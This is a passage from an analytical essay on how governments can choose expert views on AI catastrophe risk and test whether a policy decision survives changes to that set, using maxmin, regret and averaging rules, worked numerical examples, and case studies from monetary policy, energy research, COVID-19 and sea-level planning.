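| Forecasting record | The few with scored forecasts | The few with scored forecasts | Almost nobody | Almost nobody |
| Explicit causal argument | Those who spell out the steps | Those who explain what would slow AI down | Most, for harms already on record | Those who publish their evidence |
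| Nomination by governments | Varies by government | Varies by government | Varies by government | Varies by government |
| Support among the public or those affected | Those with a following | Those with a following | Those who speak for people harmed | Few |

Technical expertise is the most natural basis for deciding whose views count. It helps with questions such as whether an AI system could deceive its developers, but much less with whether companies will adopt AI quickly or governments will respond in time. It is therefore sensible to ask each expert only about the steps they understand, but the government then has to assemble each prior from several people's answers. This is risky, because some combinations of assumptions in the Livermore earthquake study produced results that perhaps nobody believed.

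Company leaders may know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but their financial interest can bias them in either direction. A leader might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or play it up to make the product seem powerful or to burden smaller rivals with rules. Since the direction of the bias is unclear, nobody can simply correct for it. Seismic hazard studies suggest a better approach, which is to let such people argue for a view but have others decide how much it counts.

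Choosing experts by their forecasting records is attractive because those records are hard to fake. But judging by the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, this test would shorten the list without favoring either side. It would also remove most people who study present harms, because they mainly document what has already happened.

An explicit causal argument is the best of the five grounds for admitting a prior. Whoever proposes the prior has to say what would lead to the outcome, which steps anyone has observed, and what evidence would count against the argument. Someone who gives a number without reasons fails this test, whether the number is 20 percent or 0.1 percent. But a detailed story can make an unlikely event seem likely, as the answers to AI Impacts' question about losing control suggest, so an evaluator should ask for evidence about each step and give no credit for vividness.

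The philosopher Helen Longino's work on scientific criticism suggests how to treat dissenters. She argues that a scientific community owes critics a real hearing, but that both sides must share some standards and respond to each other's objections. An evaluator can apply this test without first deciding who is right, because it concerns only conduct. Both camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration pass, because they named observations that would change their forecasts. Someone who keeps repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation fails, even if millions of people agree. Rezai and van der Ploeg's reason for admitting climate denial would therefore not be enough.

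Nomination by a government shows that an expert is politically acceptable to it. *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of the Safety Report, lists nominees from very different backgrounds. Britain and Canada nominated their chief science advisers, France and Singapore nominated officials, Brazil and Chile nominated academics, and Japan nominated someone from Sony. The United States nominated a Department of Commerce official for that edition but has no nominee for the 2026 edition. The lack of a US nominee is not evidence about AI risk, so it is no reason to add a prior to the set or remove one.

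However, governments are more likely to use an assessment they helped create, and their nominees can take part without controlling the science. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, proposed that a committee of experts draft the UN's annual report and a separate advisory council review it. The Safety Report already works roughly like this.

Support among the public, or among the people affected, is a good reason to add an outcome to the list but a poor reason to accept a probability. Take the earlier precaution, which costs 30 and prevents a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. Suppose people harmed by existing AI systems point out that the same 30 could prevent present harms worth 60. If the government can afford only one of the two, the precaution is the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe is above 6 percent, rather than 3 percent. Their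 point changes the decision without forecasting catastrophe, so an official who asked them only for a probability would miss it.

### Choosing experts who already agree

The most common complaint about AI risk panels is that organizers choose people because they take the danger seriously, then cite their concern as evidence of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the selection starts much earlier. People often go into AI research because they think AI can change the world, and others may take up forecasting because they already worry about extinction. They also say that giving a high probability of doom has become a way for safety researchers to show commitment.

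How much biased recruitment matters depends on the decision rule. Imagine 1,000 qualified people, of whom 900 put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and 100 put it at 20 percent. The average is 2.9 percent, so someone who averages the forecasts wouldn't buy the precaution that costs 30. If the organizers are nine times as likely to recruit a worried person as an unworried one, the panel splits evenly, the average rises to 10.5 percent, and the precaution looks well worth buying. Someone who uses maxmin acts on the highest forecast, which is 20 percent with or without the bias, so the decision stays the same.

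Leaving out a whole camp does change the maxmin decision, and skeptics can leave one out as easily as worriers can. A skeptic who treats a high estimate as a sign of bad judgment would exclude all 100 worried people, find that every remaining expert says 1 percent, and cite this as a consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this mistake. They say nobody should reject a view merely for being unorthodox, but also that the AI safety community deserves no deference on AI safety. They list many reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate it. They defend this by saying people who want to restrict AI have the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for making policy, but it isn't a fair way to find out which forecasts are biased.

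One way to catch both mistakes is to ask whether a rule would have admitted the same person if they had reached the opposite conclusion. The criterion "has published research on how language models work" passes this test. "Works on preventing AI catastrophe" mostly fails, since few people choose that job if they think the danger is imaginary. "Has exposed exaggerated claims about AI" also fails, since few people choose that work if they think the danger is serious. The UN's written criteria pass, although its critics could reasonably object that reviewers may apply neutral criteria in a biased way.

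The subject a body studies can also make its findings look circular. Bengio and colleagues' report exists because of a summit on AI safety and covers emerging risks by design, so devoting most of its pages to danger is not evidence that danger outweighs benefit. This doesn't weaken its evidence for each particular risk, which readers can check whatever they think of the people who compiled it.

### Whether any probability of extinction is fit to use

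Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no probability of extinction from AI is good enough to guide policy, which would mean governments shouldn't collect priors from any camp. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to estimate how often large ones happen. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

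That leaves personal judgment. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a fairly high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a fairly low one from the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor say the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record can't justify these judgments. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the better forecaster needs about 100 million questions to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. With the Brier score, another accuracy measure, the forecaster needs about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

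This overstates the difficulty. Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and that only one question in 100 is about a rare event. If both forecasters answer the same questions, and every question is about an unrelated event with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,500 questions are enough with the logarithmic score. A tournament of that size is large but not impossible. It still wouldn't show that someone good at forecasting rare floods or bank failures is also good at forecasting AI catastrophe, and this part of their objection seems right.

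Their last argument is political. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Before a government bans a model's release, it should be able to explain the forecast behind the ban. They don't object to all forecasts of unique events, and they accept that better evidence could change their view.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the numbers on practical grounds. Probabilities let readers see who predicts AI progress well, and governments can use them alongside scenarios and other qualitative predictions. Both points are true, but they mostly support forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also accept.

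A reader of the original essay raised an objection that is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they know this. Another reader pointed out that people who give a probability of doom usually don't say which policies they are assuming. Climate scientists can describe a world that makes no effort to cut emissions, but AI has no obvious equivalent, because companies work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. This is another reason to ask for a separate forecast for each policy.

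Policymakers who refuse to use probabilities also face the question of whose view counts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. The precaution that costs 30 fails this test, however many experts say 20 percent, because it would waste money if the risk were close to zero. A similar precaution that also prevented 35 worth of ordinary computer crime would pass. In effect, a policy must be worthwhile under every prior in the set, including the lowest, so the most relaxed expert has the power that the most alarmed expert has under maxmin.

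This will seem reasonable to someone who thinks restrictions need a stronger justification than inaction, but not to someone who thinks people exposed to a danger are also owed a justification. The same reader suggested looking for policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible. That is good advice when such policies exist, but it doesn't settle cases where a high risk would call for a different policy than a negligible one.

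Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a single number, such as a survey median, which hides how little anyone knows. It is weaker against a set of priors, which at least shows the disagreement. But a set of priors is useful only if there is some test for deciding which views to include.

Forecasts of AI milestones partly solve this problem, because they can test a camp's causal argument even when its estimate of extinction risk can't be tested. People who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies should say how quickly they expect people and businesses to adopt it. Bengio and colleagues report that Americans have adopted general-purpose AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet, which counts against a forecast of slow personal use. But reported use in the United States ranged from 18 percent in the information sector to 1.4 percent in construction and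 agriculture, so a forecast of slow change across the whole economy is still defensible. People who expect a catastrophe should likewise say what results they expect from tests of AI systems, and by when.

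## Checking whether the decision survives a different membership

Some people will object to a government's list of views on AI risk, however carefully it chooses them. The objection matters only if a different list would lead to a different decision. The government can test this with five checks, done in order.

Suppose four camps put the chance of a severe harm from AI at 0.1, 1, 5 and 40 percent. The harm would cost 100, and a safety measure that costs 2 would halve its chance. If the chance is p without the measure, the expected loss is 100p without it and 2 + 50p with it. The two are equal when 50p = 2, so the break-even probability is 4 percent.

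| Chance of harm | Expected loss without the measure | Expected loss with it | Adopt the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2.05 | No |
| 1% | 1 | 2.5 | No |
| 5% | 5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 40% | 40 | 22 | Yes |

### Find the binding prior for each option

Both options have their highest expected loss under the 40 percent camp's prior, so that prior is binding for both. Maxmin selects the measure because its expected loss of 22 is lower than the other option's 40.

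The analyst should then ask whether anyone finds the worst-case prior believable. Hansen and Sargent (2019) quote a test that I. J. Good proposed in 1952, under which a worst-case choice is acceptable only if the decision maker finds the worst-case prior reasonable. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, they agree that this prior deserves serious inspection, but they don't treat it as the decision maker's belief.

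Good's test is too strict for this example. Anyone whose estimate is above 4 percent would adopt the measure, including someone who finds 40 percent absurd but accepts 5 percent. With only two options, many priors can support the same choice. The choice depends more closely on the binding prior when the options lie on a continuous scale, such as the level of a tax or an interest rate.

In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2005) found a case in which one model almost completely determined the decision. They compared rules for setting interest rates across four models of the economy, all in use at the European Central Bank, and looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Then they worked out which weights on the models would lead someone minimizing the average loss to choose the same rule. One model had to receive 96 to 100 percent of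 the weight, depending on how much the bank cared about steady output, and two of the others received none. The dominant model describes the economy that is hardest to stabilize, so its losses are high even under the rule that suits it best.

Kuester and Wieland expect most policymakers to find such weights excessive. They also found that a small error in carrying out the worst-case rule could cause large losses in a model that had almost no influence on the choice. An analyst should therefore check how the chosen option performs under every member, including when people carry it out slightly wrong.

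### Remove each member in turn

The next table shows the results of removing camps from the set. The brackets give the scores without and with the measure, in that order, and lower is better. The smooth rule uses φ(x) = −e^(−0.1x), where x is minus the expected loss. Its score for each option is the certain loss that would be equally bad under the rule.

| Camps in the set | Maxmin | Min-max regret | Equal-weight average | Smooth rule, equal weights |
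|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Adopt (40, 22) | Adopt (18, 1.95) | Adopt (11.5, 7.8) | Adopt (26.8, 11.9) |
| All but the 40% camp | Adopt (5, 4.5) | Reject (0.5, 1.95) | Reject (2.0, 3.0) | Reject (2.3, 3.1) |
| Only the 0.1% and 1% camps | Reject (1, 2.5) | Reject (0, 1.95) | Reject (0.6, 2.3) | Reject (0.6, 2.3) |

Removing any one of the other three camps doesn't change the choice under any of these rules. Removing the 40 percent camp changes it under every rule except maxmin. The maxmin choice stays the same because the 5 percent camp becomes the binding prior and is still above the break-even. In the ten-expert example, however, the maxmin choice depended on the most alarmed expert, since nobody else was above the threshold.

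Removing one member at a time can make a decision look more robust than it is. The maxmin choice stays the same if either the 5 percent or the 40 percent camp is removed, but changes if both are. The analyst should therefore keep removing the binding prior until the choice changes, and record how many camps were removed.

Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2023), in *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, carried out a much larger check of this kind. They paired each of three expert studies of future energy costs with the climate damages from each of DICE, PAGE and FUND, which gave nine sets of beliefs. The options were 243 research portfolios, one for each combination of low, medium or high spending on five technologies. They discarded every portfolio that another beat under all nine sets of beliefs. With a carbon tax of $125 per tonne of carbon dioxide, 16 remained.

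All 16 portfolios include high spending on solar power and electricity from biomass, so dropping experts or damage models wouldn't change those two decisions. The equal-weight average gives a portfolio with medium spending on nuclear research and low spending on liquid biofuels. Maxmin raises biofuel spending to high, while min-max regret keeps it low and raises nuclear spending to high.

Kanyako and colleagues then tried about 5,150 ways of dividing the weight among the expert studies. Almost every division led to high nuclear spending ($178 million a year) with DICE's damages and medium spending ($19 million a year) with PAGE's or FUND's. Someone deciding how much to spend on nuclear should therefore study the damage models before recruiting more energy experts. The exact portfolios are less useful, because the study leaves out wind power and its expert forecasts date from 2008 to 2014.

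A decision can depend on which models are in the set even when removing models can't change the ranking. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) used 17 models of COVID-19 to compare four plans for reopening workplaces in a US county of 100,000 people. The predicted number of infections varied widely, but every model ranked immediate reopening worst on that measure. Someone who cared only about infections would therefore reject immediate reopening whichever of these models were included. But immediate reopening also kept workplaces closed for the fewest days. Anyone weighing days closed against infections needs to know how many infections each plan would cause, so their choice could depend on which models are included.

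### Add the strongest rejected candidate

The strongest rejected candidate is the one that would most weaken the case for the leading option, which may not be the one with the most extreme forecast. In the four-camp example, adding a camp that puts the chance of harm at 90 percent would only strengthen the case for the measure, and adding one that puts it at one in a billion wouldn't change the choice under any of the four rules.

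A camp that thinks the measure would backfire is a more serious challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, suspect that restrictions on AI development would increase the risk of extinction. Suppose the analyst had rejected a camp that expects the measure to shift development toward less careful companies and raise the chance of harm from 5 to 10 percent. By this camp's forecast, the expected loss is 5 without the measure and 2 + 10 = 12 with it.

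If this camp joins the other four, all four rules still select the measure. But if the 40 percent camp then leaves, the worst-case loss is 12 with the measure and 5 without it, so maxmin rejects the measure. Removing the 40 percent camp did not change maxmin's choice before the new camp joined, so the analyst should repeat the removals after adding a candidate.

### Merge near-copies

Suppose the 1 percent camp has published its forecast in many reports, and the analyst enters each one separately. With k entries for this camp and one for each of the others, the average chance of harm in percent is

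(0.1 + 5 + 40 + k) / (3 + k)

The government adopts the measure with 11 entries, when the average is 4.01 percent, but rejects it with 12, when the average is 3.81 percent. Merging the entries restores the original choice. Under the smooth rule, the government would not reject the measure until there were 255 entries.

Merging versions of a model can change the decision under maxmin. Suppose the 5 percent forecast comes from one version of a model and another version gives 2 percent. If the analyst replaces them with their average, 3.5 percent, and excludes the 40 percent camp, every remaining forecast is below the break-even and maxmin rejects the measure. When using maxmin, the analyst should therefore keep each version's forecast unless there is reason to think it is wrong.

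### Solve for the point at which the choice changes

The last check replaces the question of whether to admit the 40 percent camp with the question of how much weight it would need. The other three camps, weighted equally, average 6.1/3 = 2.03 percent. If the 40 percent camp has weight w, the overall average reaches the break-even when

40w + 2.03(1 − w) = 4

w = 1.97/37.97 = 5.2 percent

For the smooth rule, the analyst averages e^(0.1 × expected loss) for each option. Across the other three camps, this average is 1.2547 without the measure and 1.3600 with it. For the 40 percent camp, the values are e^4 = 54.598 and e^2.2 = 9.025. The options are equally good when

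1.2547(1 − w) + 54.598w = 1.3600(1 − w) + 9.025w

w = 0.1053/45.678 = 0.23 percent

A government that averages can therefore reject the measure if it gives the 40 percent camp a 1 in 50 chance of being right, but not if it gives the camp a 1 in 10 chance. Under the smooth rule, a chance of about 1 in 430 is enough to justify the measure. Few people could say whether a rival theory's chance of being right is higher or lower than that, so with this curve, including the camp at all practically decides whether to adopt the measure.

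The analyst can also hold the weights equal and lower the camp's forecast from 40 percent. The choice changes when the forecast reaches 9.9 percent under the average, 7.9 percent under min-max regret and 7.3 percent under the smooth rule. A disagreement within the camp over whether the figure should be 40 or 20 percent therefore does not affect the choice.

Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, used the same kind of calculation to examine whether the Port of Los Angeles should add 1 percent to the cost of a terminal upgrade to protect the terminal against extreme flooding. Their method, robust decision making, starts with a proposed decision and searches for the conditions in which it would be a mistake.

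They tested 500 combinations of assumptions, and the protection paid for itself in 173. Most of those had three things in common: the sea rises quickly, by about 2 meters by 2100, the terminal lasts more than 50 years, and storms push the water higher than they do now. If P is the probability of all three, the protection breaks even when

P × (average saving if all three hold) + (1 − P) × (average saving otherwise) = 0

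This gave a P of about 7 percent, which Sriver and colleagues calculated before turning to the climate evidence. Two published sets of projections, with quite different upper limits, put the chance of the sea-level condition at 14 and 16 percent, so the choice between them hardly mattered. To reach P, the other two conditions would need a joint probability of about one half. No terminal at the port had lasted as long as one of these conditions required, and the other, the storm condition, was at the high end of the evidence. Sriver and colleagues therefore concluded that the port could reasonably decline. An analysis with a single probability distribution gave the same advice.

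### Signs of a badly built set

The most worrying sign is that someone chose the members after seeing the results. An exclusion is suspect if it came after the first calculations, or if the reason for it applies equally to a camp that stayed. Looking at the decision first can be legitimate, though. Sriver and colleagues deliberately made their ranges wide enough to include the point where the port's choice would change, so that they could find it and then judge how likely it was. That reason would not justify narrowing a range to hide the point.

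Another sign is a list with many more entries than independent sources, especially if merging the relatives changes the choice.

A binding prior that nobody will defend is also a warning sign, especially if the analyst built it by combining one expert's view of AI capabilities with another's view of safeguards. Livermore's earthquake study combined different experts' views in a similar way. The analyst should look for a named person who accepts the whole combination, and should search outside the panel if nobody on it does.

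The set may also cover a narrower range than the published forecasts. For its highest emissions scenario, the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 meters by 2100, with about a one-third chance of an outcome outside that range. A port that admitted only forecasts within the range would not have considered the 2-meter rise on which its decision depended. DeCanio and colleagues did better with discount rates, choosing seven that roughly span the ones economists have used.

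Finally, members may have answered different questions. In the first round of the COVID-19 study, the modeling groups disagreed about how many days workplaces would be closed under a plan that kept them closed throughout. They had started counting from different dates, and the disagreement disappeared after they talked.

### If the choice does change

When the evidence doesn't identify a best option, *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study of an invasive species, suggests collecting more information, choosing the option with the best worst case, or deciding on other grounds. The second suggestion is the maxmin rule, which is one of the rules in dispute, so it won't satisfy people who reject it.

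Looking for another option may be more productive. Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Reopening California*, stress-tested 78 reopening strategies and found that fixed limits on COVID-19 cases might work less well than limits that changed over time. In the four-camp example, suppose a smaller measure costs 0.4 and cuts the chance of harm by a quarter. With all four camps in the set, a government that averages would still choose the full measure. Without the 40 percent camp, it would choose the smaller one, with an expected loss of 1.9 compared with 2.0 for doing nothing. The argument about that camp would then be about how much to do instead of whether to do anything.

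The new option has the opposite effect under maxmin. The full measure used to be the maxmin choice with or without the 40 percent camp, but without that camp the smaller measure now wins, 4.15 to 4.5. The analyst therefore has to repeat the checks whenever the list of options changes.

### What to disclose

Readers can repeat these checks only if the analyst publishes enough information:

- The decision, the options, the outcome and its deadline, and the decision rule, with the date on which the analyst fixed each one.
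- Every candidate considered, including those rejected, with the reason and the name of whoever decided.
- Each member's forecast for every option, and any change to it after the member saw other people's results.
- Who paid for the work, who recruited the members, and what financial or professional interests they have.
- Which members share data, code or training, and how the analyst counted them.
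- The binding prior for each option, and who defends it.
- Every removal, addition or merger that changes the choice, along with the break-even probability or weight.

Kanyako and colleagues archived their model runs and expert data, so anyone can repeat the analysis with a different set of models or experts. Shea and colleagues described their open call for models and had each group fill in a checklist of its assumptions. They also reported that one group first submitted results in the second round, after joining the discussion of the other groups' results. They published the models' results without the groups' names. Anonymity helped keep prestige out of the discussion, but it also prevents an outsider who removes the most pessimistic model from finding out why it was pessimistic.
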